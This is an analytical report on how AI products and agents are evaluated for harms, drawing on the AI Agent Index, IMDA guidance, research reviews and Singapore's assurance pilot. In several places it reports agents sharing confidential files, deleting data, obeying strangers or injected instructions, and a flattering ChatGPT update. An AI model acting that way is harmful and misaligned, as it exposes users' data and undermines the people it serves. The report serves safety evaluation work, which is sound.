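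Even if every incident were labelled correctly, the counts would be hard to interpret without knowing how much people use each type of product. Muse passed 10 million downloads within about two months of its launch. A rise in reported incidents with agents could mean that agents had become more dangerous or that many more people were using them.

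## Audits and reviews of what is tested

An incident seldom shows which tests a developer ran. Some researchers have reviewed what developers publish about their products, and others have counted what research papers on agents measure. These reviews cover far more products and tests than a handful of incidents can. Their main weakness is that they miss the tests companies run but never publish.

### The AI Agent Index

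*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, such as its price, the language model it uses, whether the user can stop it, and how its developer tested it for safety. Its 1,350 fields describe what was public on 31 December 2025.

The researchers started from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to take several steps towards a goal with little supervision, make changes outside the conversation, and handle many kinds of task. It also had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills, and either popular or made by a prominent company. These rules exclude agents built for a single profession and products that only search and summarise. The doctors' system would not have qualified, and the Index can't show whether developers of RAG systems or plain chatbots disclose more about their tests than agent developers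 do.

Seven of the researchers filled in the fields from documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations, and a second person checked each entry. They sometimes opened an account to look at a product, but they did not test how any agent behaved. They recorded only information about the agent itself, so a company's tests of the underlying language model generally did not count.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails (built-in limits on what the agent can do), sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), the types of risk the developer evaluated, the results of its own safety tests, testing by outsiders, benchmark results, programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents.

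Staufer and colleagues found no information for 135 (56%) of these 240 safety fields across the 30 products. In the other 37 fields, information was missing about 8% of the time. The table breaks down the missing safety information by the three kinds of agent in the Index.

| Kind of agent | Products | Example | Safety fields with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms for automating work | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio | 69 of 104 (66%) |
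| Browser agents | 5 | Perplexity Comet | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat products with tools | 12 | ChatGPT Agent | 42 of 96 (44%) |

The gap between chat products and the other two kinds is large, but the order of enterprise and browser agents means little. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a University of Cambridge press release from February 2026, gives figures from an earlier version of the Index, in which browser agents did slightly worse than enterprise agents (64% against 63%). Three more empty fields would put browser agents last again.

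Two of the eight fields are also odd measures of safety disclosure. The benchmark field records how capable an agent is, and an empty incident field may mean only that nothing went wrong. Excluding both makes little difference, though. Nine products had benchmark results and eight had known incidents, so these two fields account for at most 43 of the 135 gaps, and at least 51% of the entries in the other six fields are empty.

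The fields on testing are most often empty. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 products, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Vulnerability reporting programmes were much more common, covering 18 products. These programmes are useful, but they depend on somebody outside the company finding the fault, usually after release.

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. It covered 67 agents and used different criteria, so comparing the two editions doesn't show whether disclosure has improved.

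### How many products have their own system card

A system card is a developer's description of a system's risks and the tests the developer has run. Staufer and colleagues report that four products have a card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and of those 13, only these four had published safety evaluations of the agent.

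The count of four may be too high, since the researchers count only two dedicated cards in a case study later in the same paper, those for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Their entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, suggests a reason for the difference. The entry cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, for the risks evaluated. That card has a section on the misuse of agents, and the entry also cites a red-teaming benchmark of tool use from the card as outside testing.

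Those tests are much better evidence than a chat test, since a model can refuse a request in chat and still make the forbidden call when it has tools. But Claude Code also asks the user for permission before it edits files or runs most commands, and a test of the model wouldn't show how well that permission system works. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. A complete entry in the Index is therefore a sign of openness, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer tested the finished product.

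### What developers mean by safety

The companies that build the most advanced models and the companies that sell office software publish safety documents that cover different risks. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concentrate on catastrophic risks, misuse, and whether a model behaves as its developer intended. Enterprise platforms concentrate on data security and compliance with standards. The paper's three case studies show how large this difference can be.

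OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent can operate websites, run code and connect to services such as Google Drive, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI tested it for compliance with usage policies, resistance to attempts to bypass its refusals, false statements, fairness, hacking ability, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists SecureBio as an outside tester for biological risks. OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

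Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, advertised for jobs such as sorting out an inbox, ordering groceries and planning holidays. Once it starts a task, Comet generally carries on without asking for approval, whereas ChatGPT Agent stops before sensitive steps such as paying. The researchers found no safety test results for Comet, either from Perplexity or from outsiders. Perplexity had published research on defending browsers against injected instructions, and outside security researchers had found several vulnerabilities to such instructions in Comet.

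HubSpot sells software for managing customers, and its Breeze product lets businesses build their own agents by filling in templates. These agents mostly work inside a company's own databases, which limits the damage they can do elsewhere. By default they need approval for their actions, but a customer can set one to run unsupervised whenever a record changes. HubSpot's evidence of safety consists largely of compliance with standards and laws such as SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect data, and HIPAA, the American law on health records. HubSpot also hired the firm PacketLabs to try to break in, but the researchers who reviewed Breeze found neither the firm's method nor its results.

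These documents cover different risks. A SOC 2 audit can show that HubSpot secures its servers, but an agent with legitimate access to a customer's record could still quote it to the wrong person. Perplexity's research is about instructions hidden in web pages, so it doesn't show whether Comet buys the wrong groceries. OpenAI's weapons tests protect people who are not users, but only from users who want to hurt them. They don't measure how often an agent moves a volunteer's shift by mistake.

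The Index has a field for the types of risk each developer evaluated, but its totals don't distinguish between those types. A developer that tested only for help with biological weapons would fill the field as fully as one that tested only for deleted records. The 44% figure for chat products therefore shows that their developers publish more about safety, as they define it, but not that they test for more of the eight harms.

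With enterprise platforms, it is also unclear who should do the testing. HubSpot can't foresee every agent its customers will build, and the customers can't inspect the model that HubSpot uses. Part of the 66% may reflect this division of work. A platform could reasonably leave tests of specific workflows to the customer if it said so and supplied the tools. Seven of the 13 enterprise products described guardrails that customers could set up themselves but didn't describe any sandboxing.

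### Hands-on tests in 2026

The 2025 edition on the AI Agent Index website stops at the end of that year, so it omits Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both released in 2026. Staufer and colleagues set out to record documents and did not study how agents behave. Several groups have since done so, with varying degrees of rigour.

*Agents of Chaos*, by researchers from Northeastern University and a dozen other institutions, is the closest to a realistic trial. In a live laboratory, they gave agents persistent memory, email accounts, a file system and access to the chat service Discord, then tried to make them misbehave. NDTV reports that the agents shared confidential files and deleted others. When people other than an agent's owner asked it to run commands or transfer data, it did most of what they asked. People could also fool agents with a false identity.

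DeepEval's starting metrics for agents cover none of those failures, which the study found by giving agents the kind of access that real products have. The study was an exploratory search for whatever could go wrong, so its results can't show how often an agent in ordinary use would leak a file, or which commercial products are worst.

Broader security rankings need more caution. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) covers AIRQ, a review of 100 agents already in use, and says in its headline that only 11% would survive a single hostile document. The AIRQ profile of Breeze suggests that the reviewers did not send each agent such a document. That profile, Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, assesses the risks of the product's documented default settings and relies on PacketLabs' earlier test for its main finding about injected instructions. If the other 99 profiles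 are similar, the 11% is a prediction based on written sources. Adversa also sells AI security, so it has an interest in alarming results.

In *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, the software review website G2 reports its results from running that product four times on a set of 50 customer-service tasks. The agent earned five points for each task it passed and none for a task that it failed or that was missing from the run. It passed 18.5 tasks on average, for a score of 93 out of 250. An LLM judge separately scored its answers at 83% for accuracy and 69% for compliance with policy.

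This information is valuable to a buyer, and Staufer and colleagues could find nothing like it published by HubSpot. But G2's main score has the same limitation as task completion, because an agent would lose five points whether it politely failed to issue a refund or sent the refund to a stranger. The policy score is more likely to reflect the difference, but G2 leaves it out of the total.

Another recent project compares models instead of products. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave when they act as agents, with open models doing worst. These results could help a developer choose a model, but they can't replace a test of the finished agent, because its permissions and approval steps may prevent some failures and its tools may make others possible.

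### What research papers on agents measure

Developers often borrow their tests from research, so gaps in research tests can carry over to product tests. For *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025), Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues searched for papers from January 2023 to April 2025 that proposed or used a way of evaluating agents. Two reviewers screened 138 papers and kept 84. The team recorded whether each paper used each of four kinds of metrics.

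Technical metrics, such as success rate, accuracy and speed, appeared in 83% of the papers, and safety metrics in 53%. Human-centred metrics, such as trust and usability, and economic metrics each appeared in 30%. Only 5% of the papers measured anything over a long period, which is consistent with the scarcity of tests for harm that builds up slowly.

The 53% figure probably overstates how often researchers measured harm. The safety category included robustness, legal compliance and explainability as well as alignment. A paper that measured only how well an agent explained its decisions would count, and so would one with a single safety metric among twenty others. The review doesn't report how many papers tested for leaks of private data, destructive actions or discrimination.

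More human-centred testing wouldn't necessarily detect harm. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues want researchers to measure trust because people abandon accurate tools that they don't trust. They also sensibly ask whether users' trust matches what the system can do. But a simple rating of how much people like or trust a product would have favoured the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

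Some of the review's percentages are inconsistent as reported. It finds technical metrics in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, but in only 83% of papers overall. It finds human-centred metrics in 34% of academic papers and 57% of industry papers, but in only 30% overall. An overall percentage can't be lower than the percentage in every group it combines, so the breakdown may use a different set of papers, or one set of figures may be wrong. In both sets, technical metrics are much more common than human-centred ones.

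The paper's examples of failed products are weaker evidence than its count. One is the Air Canada chatbot, which the paper lists under financial services and which may not have used AI. Another is a McDonald's drive-through assistant that added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. The examples don't show what either company had measured beforehand, so they can't show that better metrics would have prevented the failures.

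### What model developers and outsiders report

Other reviews sort tests by the harm they measure, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues surveyed safety tests of generative AI by type of harm and type of output, such as text, images or audio. They found that most tests dealt with text, some harms had few tests or none, and researchers rarely studied how a system affected its users or society.

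*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more recent count. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content (such as hate speech and violence), unequal performance for different groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

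Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. It scored 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 if it said vaguely that the developer had checked for it, 2 if it gave a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 if it gave a result with enough detail to understand it properly. The table gives six developers' average scores on the four subjects closest to the eight harms.

| Developer | Sensitive content | Bias | Unequal performance | Privacy |
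|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Meta | 1.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.36 | 0.00 |

Privacy was the lowest-scoring category for five of the six developers, and only Google averaged more than a vague mention of it. The scores measure how fully a developer reported its tests, so a developer whose model did terribly on a bias test could still score a 3. They also cover models on their own, outside any product. Privacy here mostly means whether a model repeats personal information from its training data, which is a different problem from an assistant disclosing the contents of a salary file.

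Developers reported on sensitive content more consistently than on any other subject, and testing frameworks covered it better than any other harm. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked for model developers, and their answers suggest why. One explained that companies worry about their reputation and therefore concentrate on toxicity, while bias and unequal performance seem less likely to embarrass them. Another thought that sensitive content was easier to define and measure. Both explanations are plausible. Better metrics would help if measurement is the obstacle, but a developer concerned mainly with reputation might ignore a good metric for a harm that gets no press coverage.

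The comparison favors outsiders, who scored 2.64 on average against 0.77 for developers. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject by name, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it tested for bias. They scored every developer's report on all seven subjects, including those the developer never set out to cover. The gap shows that specialists describe their tests in more detail, but it exaggerates how much of the whole field outsiders cover. Outsiders also concentrate on popular models from the United States and China.

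Reuel and colleagues also write that developers' reporting on bias has declined. Comparisons within single companies support this best. Meta, for example, reported detailed bias results for its early models but made only vague statements about bias for its most recent model in the study. The averages across all developers are less clear. The average bias score fell to 0.32 for models released in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third, its highest since early 2023. With only 11 to 22 models in each of those quarters, the average depends heavily on which companies released models.

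Even this review's seven subjects leave out several of the eight harms, including destructive actions, injected instructions and damage over a long conversation, because a bare model has no tools and the study looked only at effects that developers can assess without a particular use in mind. The review does include pollution and poor working conditions, which affect people who never use the model. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators.

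### What companies that use agents report

Most organisations that run agents are not well-known developers and do not write papers. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents, from nearly 2,000 companies, said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Very few of those companies will ever publish a system card, so surveys are one of the few ways to learn what they do.

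The available figures are more about control of AI agents than testing. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* covers a survey published in October 2026 by the security company Salt Security. Only 17.5% of respondents could interrupt an agent automatically, and 12.5% fully tracked what their agents did. 49.8% reported or suspected that an agent had done something unauthorised.

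Salt sells products for this problem, and "report or suspect" covers both confirmed cases and suspicions. The tracking figure is still relevant to testing because metrics such as Tool Permission and Task Completion need a record of the agent's steps, and a company that doesn't keep full records can't run them properly on live use. Such a company might still have tested the agent thoroughly before release, when keeping records is easier, but the survey can't show whether it did or which harms it looked for.

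### Undisclosed and untested

An empty field in the Index is not evidence that a developer ran no test. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. The 135 empty safety fields are gaps in public information, and the developers may have run excellent tests, poor ones or none.

Public discussion of the Index has sometimes confused safety tests that were not disclosed with tests that were never run. The University of Cambridge press release says that developers are "withholding evidence of the safety practices", which implies that the evidence exists. Later in the release, Staufer warns that safety evaluation is falling behind deployment, which implies that much of the testing never happened. The Index can't establish either. The paper's suggestion that selective disclosure amounts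 to a weak form of "safety-washing" has the same problem, because it assumes that companies ran safety tests and have results to select from.

Some undisclosed tests exist. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry describes safety testing for injected instructions but lists "None found" for the results, so the tests were apparently run, but the public can't see how Comet did. The Breeze case is similar. Adversa AI writes that PacketLabs' test confirmed that HubSpot had not completely fixed the problem of injected instructions. If that is accurate, the test produced a result that customers would want to know, yet the Index's researchers had not found it. This shows that a careful search can miss something that a different reader finds.

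Some harms go unreported because nobody tested for them. OpenAI, for example, admitted that it had no required test for sycophancy when it released its flattering update to ChatGPT. In ten interviews by Reuel and colleagues, people described both undisclosed results and tests that were never run. One said that companies leave out environmental impacts because they don't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they support adoption of the product, affect business results or are legally required. A third said that their non-profit lacked the staff to run them. Ten interviews can't show how common each explanation is across the industry, but they do show that some results are missing because there was no test.

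The Index might have settled more questions if more developers had replied to it. On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent each company a draft of its entry and invited corrections by 11 January. Only 23% of the companies responded at all, and developers made substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. The researchers included those comments in the final version.

For those four products, the replies make the entries more trustworthy, because someone with inside knowledge had looked for mistakes. For the rest, a company's silence is weak evidence of whether it runs tests. The email asked companies to check what the researchers had gathered, and it explained that "None found" meant no public information. A company with many private tests could therefore have had nothing to correct, and a company with no tests could also have stayed silent. Others may have missed the email, which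 arrived shortly before Christmas. The researchers promised to keep the correspondence confidential, so outsiders can't see what any company said.

Some empty fields are probably mistakes, but the developers' silence makes it unlikely that most are. A developer that thought the researchers had overlooked its published safety evaluation had a month to send them a link, and can still submit a correction through the website.

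The difference between a test that was never run and one that was run but not disclosed matters less to a customer choosing a product than to a researcher. An undisclosed test may have made the product safer, but the customer can't tell which harms it covered or whether the product passed. Large customers can ask the supplier. A hospital considering an agent, for example, could ask whether the finished product, with its tools connected, had been tested for leaks of one patient's record to another patient, and what the result was. If the supplier had run no such test, the hospital would know it had to run one itself.

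## Test plans that start from harms

A hospital whose supplier never tested for leaks between patients' records has to plan that test itself. It could start from a published list of harms, from what the product can do, or from failures recorded in the product's logs, since knowing that the product is a RAG system doesn't help much.

### Fixed lists of harms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the broadest list. Its Generative AI Profile is a voluntary guide to twelve risks, and Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reprints it. The first four are help with weapons of mass destruction, confabulation (false statements made with confidence), dangerous or hateful content, and data privacy. BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI* summarises an April 2024 draft that also covered bias, information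 security, intellectual property and environmental damage.

NIST's list therefore includes some harms to people who never use the product, such as pollution. It covers the actions of AI agents less well. The information security heading covers an agent that an attacker tricks into deleting records, but no heading clearly covers an agent that deletes them by mistake. The headings also describe risks to manage, so a developer still has to turn each one into a test.

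AILuminate's safety benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a ready-made test that sends prompts about hazards such as violent crime and hate, and measures how often the responses are unacceptable. It scores only text, so it can't detect a harmful tool call. Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends this benchmark in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), but for only one of the kit's five risks, undesirable content, and only for Western settings. For attempts to get past a product's safeguards, the Starter Kit lists a second AILuminate benchmark, which MLCommons was still developing.

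The five risks in the Starter Kit are inaccuracy, bias in decision making, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, including instructions planted in documents. The bias tests fill a gap in the vendors' documentation. Parity testing compares results across groups, and perturbation testing changes one attribute, such as a patient's sex, to see whether the decision changes. Either test could show that a triage chatbot underrates women's symptoms.

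IMDA recommends no public benchmark for bias or data leakage, because fairness depends on the decision being made and leakage depends on which data the product can access. Those are good reasons, but without a recommended benchmark, developers have to build their own tests for bias and data leakage, which vendors also neglect.

The Starter Kit covers only products that generate text, and IMDA plans to add agents later. It recommends red teaming for multi-turn conversations, but has no test for dependence or a growing delusion. It does tell developers to consider non-users when judging how serious a risk is, such as patients whose doctors use a diagnosis tool.

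A fixed list also doesn't guarantee that anyone will test for everything on it. The Starter Kit tells developers to pick the risks that matter for their product, and says data leakage "could be less of a concern" for its example medical chatbot because only staff use it. That is poor reasoning for the doctors' system, since a doctor has no right to read every patient's record. IMDA does advise a small leakage test even for internal products, and a hospital should run one.

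### Choosing tests by what a product can do

IMDA's separate guidance for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists features that make an agent riskier, including access to sensitive data, exposure to outside systems, permission to change data as well as read it, actions that are hard to reverse, and freedom to decide its own steps.

These features are a better basis for choosing tests than product type. Under Microsoft's restrictions, the developers of the doctors' system could test for leaks only if they built it as an agent. If they chose tests based on the system's access to patients' records, they would run the same leakage test whether or not they built it as an agent.

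The table applies this idea to six of the eight harms. The first three rows follow from IMDA's list. The last three are additions, because the framework has no risk factor for long conversations, decisions between people, or effects on outsiders.

| If the product can | Test for | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Read private data | Disclosure | Ask about one patient when the collection also holds a similar patient's record |
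| Read text that strangers wrote | Obedience to injected instructions | Plant an instruction in an email and check every tool call |
| Change or delete things | Unauthorised or destructive action | Give the travel planner a reason to cancel a booking, then check the booking system |
| Decide between people | Discriminatory treatment | Change only the name on an application and compare results over many runs |
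| Talk to one person for weeks | Damage over a long conversation | Replay a worrying message with and without the earlier conversation |
| Affect people who are not users | Harm to non-users | State which shifts a volunteer can't work, and fail any schedule that includes them |

IMDA's advice on testing is less specific than its list of risk factors. It suggests testing whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, calls the right tools and handles errors, and cites Microsoft's agent evaluators as an example. The framework warns of data breaches and unfair actions, but none of those four tests is designed to find either. A developer who carefully assessed what an agent could do might still choose the usual agent metrics.

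The advice on how to run the tests is stronger. IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow in a realistic environment, many times and with varied data. This would help testers catch rare failures and harm that appears only in a tool call.

Singapore is still developing its guidance on agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), mentions that IMDA is also writing guidelines for testing agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA added case studies to the framework in May.

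In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) describe a more detailed method they developed for Singapore's government technology agency. A developer lists a system's capabilities, such as running code, making payments or managing files, and looks up the risks of each in a register. The developer then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and keeps those that reach the organisation's thresholds for both.

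They argue that capabilities are a better unit than tools because one tool can do many things. An agent with access to GitHub can read code, change it or post a comment. For the same reason, a metric that compares only tool names could pass an agent that used GitHub to attack a volunteer.

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two hypothetical agents. For an agent that searches the web and writes reports, the method keeps 10 of 38 possible risks. For one that builds and runs web apps, it keeps 25 of 48, partly because the company behind it accepts less risk. Database deletion is one of those 25, with a score of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. It stays on the list because both of the company's thresholds are 3. With an impact threshold of 4, the company would have dropped database deletion, the failure Replit's customer suffered.

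The researchers based those scores on their own judgement and left testing the method in practice to future work. The register also leads to controls, such as a filter for injected instructions, instead of tests. Developers could write a test for each control to check whether it works.

### Reading a product's own logs

Error analysis starts from records of real runs rather than a list. Husain and Shankar advise teams to read these records, describe what went wrong, and write tests for the failures they find. *Should I use “ready-to-use” evaluation metrics?* (2025), on Husain's website hamel.dev, answers no, arguing that ready-made scores for qualities like helpfulness may have nothing to do with how a product fails, so a good score creates false confidence.

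*Choosing what to evaluate*, a guide from Langfuse, which sells software for recording and testing AI applications, explains the steps. A reviewer reads 30 to 50 runs, marks each as a pass or fail, and notes anything that seems wrong. The team groups the notes into types of failure. It fixes what it can by changing the instructions, then creates a yes-or-no score for each remaining type it needs to track.

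Langfuse's guide includes an example from OpenAI in which a generic accuracy score would have drawn attention to the wrong problem. A system for processing receipts got the merchant's name wrong 85% of the time, but these errors were unrelated to the audit decisions it was built to make, and the team stopped tracking them.

Reading logs can also reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. A reviewer who read the staff assistant's tool calls could notice that it had deleted forty suppliers' records, even though that run could pass all three suites.

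But a small sample will usually miss rare harms. If a product leaks a record once in every 1,000 runs, a reviewer who reads 50 random runs has about a 5% chance of seeing a leak. Writing tests only for failures that have already happened is therefore risky when a single failure could do serious damage. Langfuse makes an exception for safety and legal requirements, recommending tests for them from day one even if nobody has seen the product break them.

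Logs can also miss harms in ways that a larger sample doesn't fix. The log of the rearranged volunteer event may show that the organiser was happy but not that one volunteer couldn't work her new shift. Discrimination is also hard to see, because each rejection letter can look reasonable until someone compares the groups. And a new product has no logs from real users, so its first users would be exposed to any failure that staff trials missed.

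Ready-made metrics can help with rare harms if teams use them to find runs worth reading, a use hamel.dev accepts. The hospital could run a privacy metric over thousands of logs and have a person read the ones it flags. Many would be false alarms, but the reviewer would be much more likely to find a real leak in the flagged logs than in a random sample.

### Singapore's pilot

The best evidence on how companies plan such tests comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 16 outside specialist firms tested the AI applications of 17 organisations. The participants came from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions and included banks, a hospital, an airport and a manufacturer. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five were for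 the public.

The pilot shows that real products often don't fit a single type. Of its 17 applications, 13 used RAG, 10 held multi-turn conversations and 3 had agentic workflows. That makes 26 labels, so at least six applications fitted more than one type.

Each organisation decided which risks mattered most, then tested some of them. Inaccuracy was the most common choice, at 15 applications, followed by content safety and breaches of rules specific to the use case at nine each, unfair bias and damage to reputation at five each, and security and inappropriate disclosure of data at three each. At least ten of the 13 applications that used RAG were therefore not tested for disclosure.

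Most participants started from risks but still chose the harms that vendors already cover best. They had some good reasons, since most of the applications were internal, 12 had a person checking the work, and the pilot was short. Accuracy also matters a great deal when a hospital summarises medical reports. But the organisations defined the risks themselves, and none of the eight categories in the results is specifically about destructive actions, harm over a long conversation, or harm to non-users.

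Where participants did think about particular people, the tests were often better than the standard ones:

- MIND Interview, which screens job candidates, compared selection rates by sex, by race and by the two combined. If an assistant invited 60% of men and 40% of women, the ratio would be 0.67, which would prompt a closer look even if every letter were polite.
- Fourtitude, which provides a chatbot to Malaysian public services, tested for content that would offend local religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. A general toxicity metric could miss such content.
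- A manufacturer's testers tried to make its internal assistant reveal confidential designs, because dishonest staff could do serious harm.

AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes a test of Changi Airport's public chatbot. One firm's tool kept rewriting hostile prompts to find ones that worked, and a second firm simulated ordinary travellers. The testers also counted questions that the chatbot refused but should have answered.

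Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding suitable test data, which was the main difficulty. Five had trouble with access to the application or its speed, and five with confidentiality. Four lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application, and four struggled to get enough time from experts. These problems would affect harm tests more than standard metrics, since a leakage test needs realistic private data and a test for dangerous doses needs a doctor.

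Most testers used only a few hundred cases, too few to find rare failures. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of independent runs. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, then 300 runs have about a 3% chance of showing a failure. Ten thousand runs have a 63% chance, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. A contributor to the pilot's report wrongly claims that 10,000 prompts would detect such a failure with 99.99% confidence, and the Starter Kit repeats the figure.

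The pilot can't show whether its tests made products safer or found more harms than a standard suite would have. IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the results, and no group of similar products used standard suites for comparison. The participants had also agreed to outside testing, so they were probably more careful than most companies. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that a follow-up programme opened in July 2025. That programme would be a good place to run the comparison.

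### The case for product-type suites

One large advantage of product-type suites is that a developer can add a ready-made metric with a few lines of code. In the pilot, many tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. A small company may reasonably decide that it has the resources for ready-made metrics but not for tests like those in the pilot.

Sharing methods between similar products can further reduce the work of testing. *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the testing firm Resaro's work with IMDA and Singapore Airlines on a RAG search assistant. They published the method so that testers of similar assistants could reuse it. Many companies have such assistants, and it would be wasteful for each to invent its own test of whether the search works.

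Tests of individual parts are also good for locating faults, and they can reveal some that don't show in the final answer. IMDA gives the example of an application that answers correctly despite retrieving irrelevant documents. It might fail on the next question. At Changi General Hospital, an application summarised patients' reports and recommended follow-up checks. The testers compared the facts it had extracted with an expert's version, then used ordinary code to work out which recommendation those facts should lead to. If the final advice was wrong, they could see which step had failed.

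That example also shows that a test of one part can be a test for harm. A wrong follow-up recommendation could injure a patient, and the hospital's testers designed their checks around that risk. AI Verify Foundation notes that a missing polyp count might make a whole summary unacceptable, even if the rest is good. The missing count would barely change a standard summary score that weights every fact equally.

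The common view that test lists should be short also has some merit. DeepEval sets a limit of five metrics, and Langfuse warns that each added metric has to be run and maintained. More metrics also mean more false alarms. Suppose each metric wrongly fails a sound release 5% of the time, independently of the others. With five metrics, about 23% of sound releases would fail at least one. With 20 metrics, about 64% would, and a team might well start to ignore the failures.

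None of these guides measures how often teams ignore scores, so the argument rests on experience and common sense. It is also stronger for scores that a team tries to improve every week than for checks that should never fail. Langfuse calls the first kind goal metrics and the second guardrails. A team could keep five goal metrics for daily work and run a dozen guardrails before each release, looking closely at the guardrails only when one fails. False alarms would still take time, so each guardrail needs a clear rule for failure and a person to check the result.

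### Combining the approaches

The three ways of planning tests have different weaknesses, so a team can use each where it works best. It can work out which harms are possible from what the product can do, then check a fixed list for any it missed. After release, it can use logs to find out what actually goes wrong. Product-type metrics help find the cause.

For the doctors' system, the team could start with what it reads and how its answers are used. It reads patients' records, so it needs a leakage test with invented records for patients who have similar names and conditions. Doctors act on its answers, so it also needs questions with known safe doses, where one wrong dose fails the run regardless of the other claims in the answer. If a dose test failed, retrieval and faithfulness scores would help show whether the system had found the wrong guideline or misread the right one.

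Testers should also consider who could be hurt without using the product, which in this case is the patient. Thinking about a product's purpose can reveal such harms. For example, CREX, a start-up in one of IMDA's case studies, makes software that estimates hotels' carbon emissions from bills and invoices. One of the risks it chose to address was that somebody might manipulate the system into reporting zero emissions, which would mislead anyone who relied on the report to choose a hotel. The metrics that DeepEval suggests for RAG systems wouldn't prompt a developer to consider this risk.

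After release, the team could read a regular sample of logs, along with every run that a privacy metric flagged, and add a test for each serious new failure. It would also need to remove tests that are no longer worth running. Langfuse suggests dropping scores that have stayed at 100% for months, except for guardrails. A leakage test that has passed for a year should stay, because the next change to the search system could make it fail.
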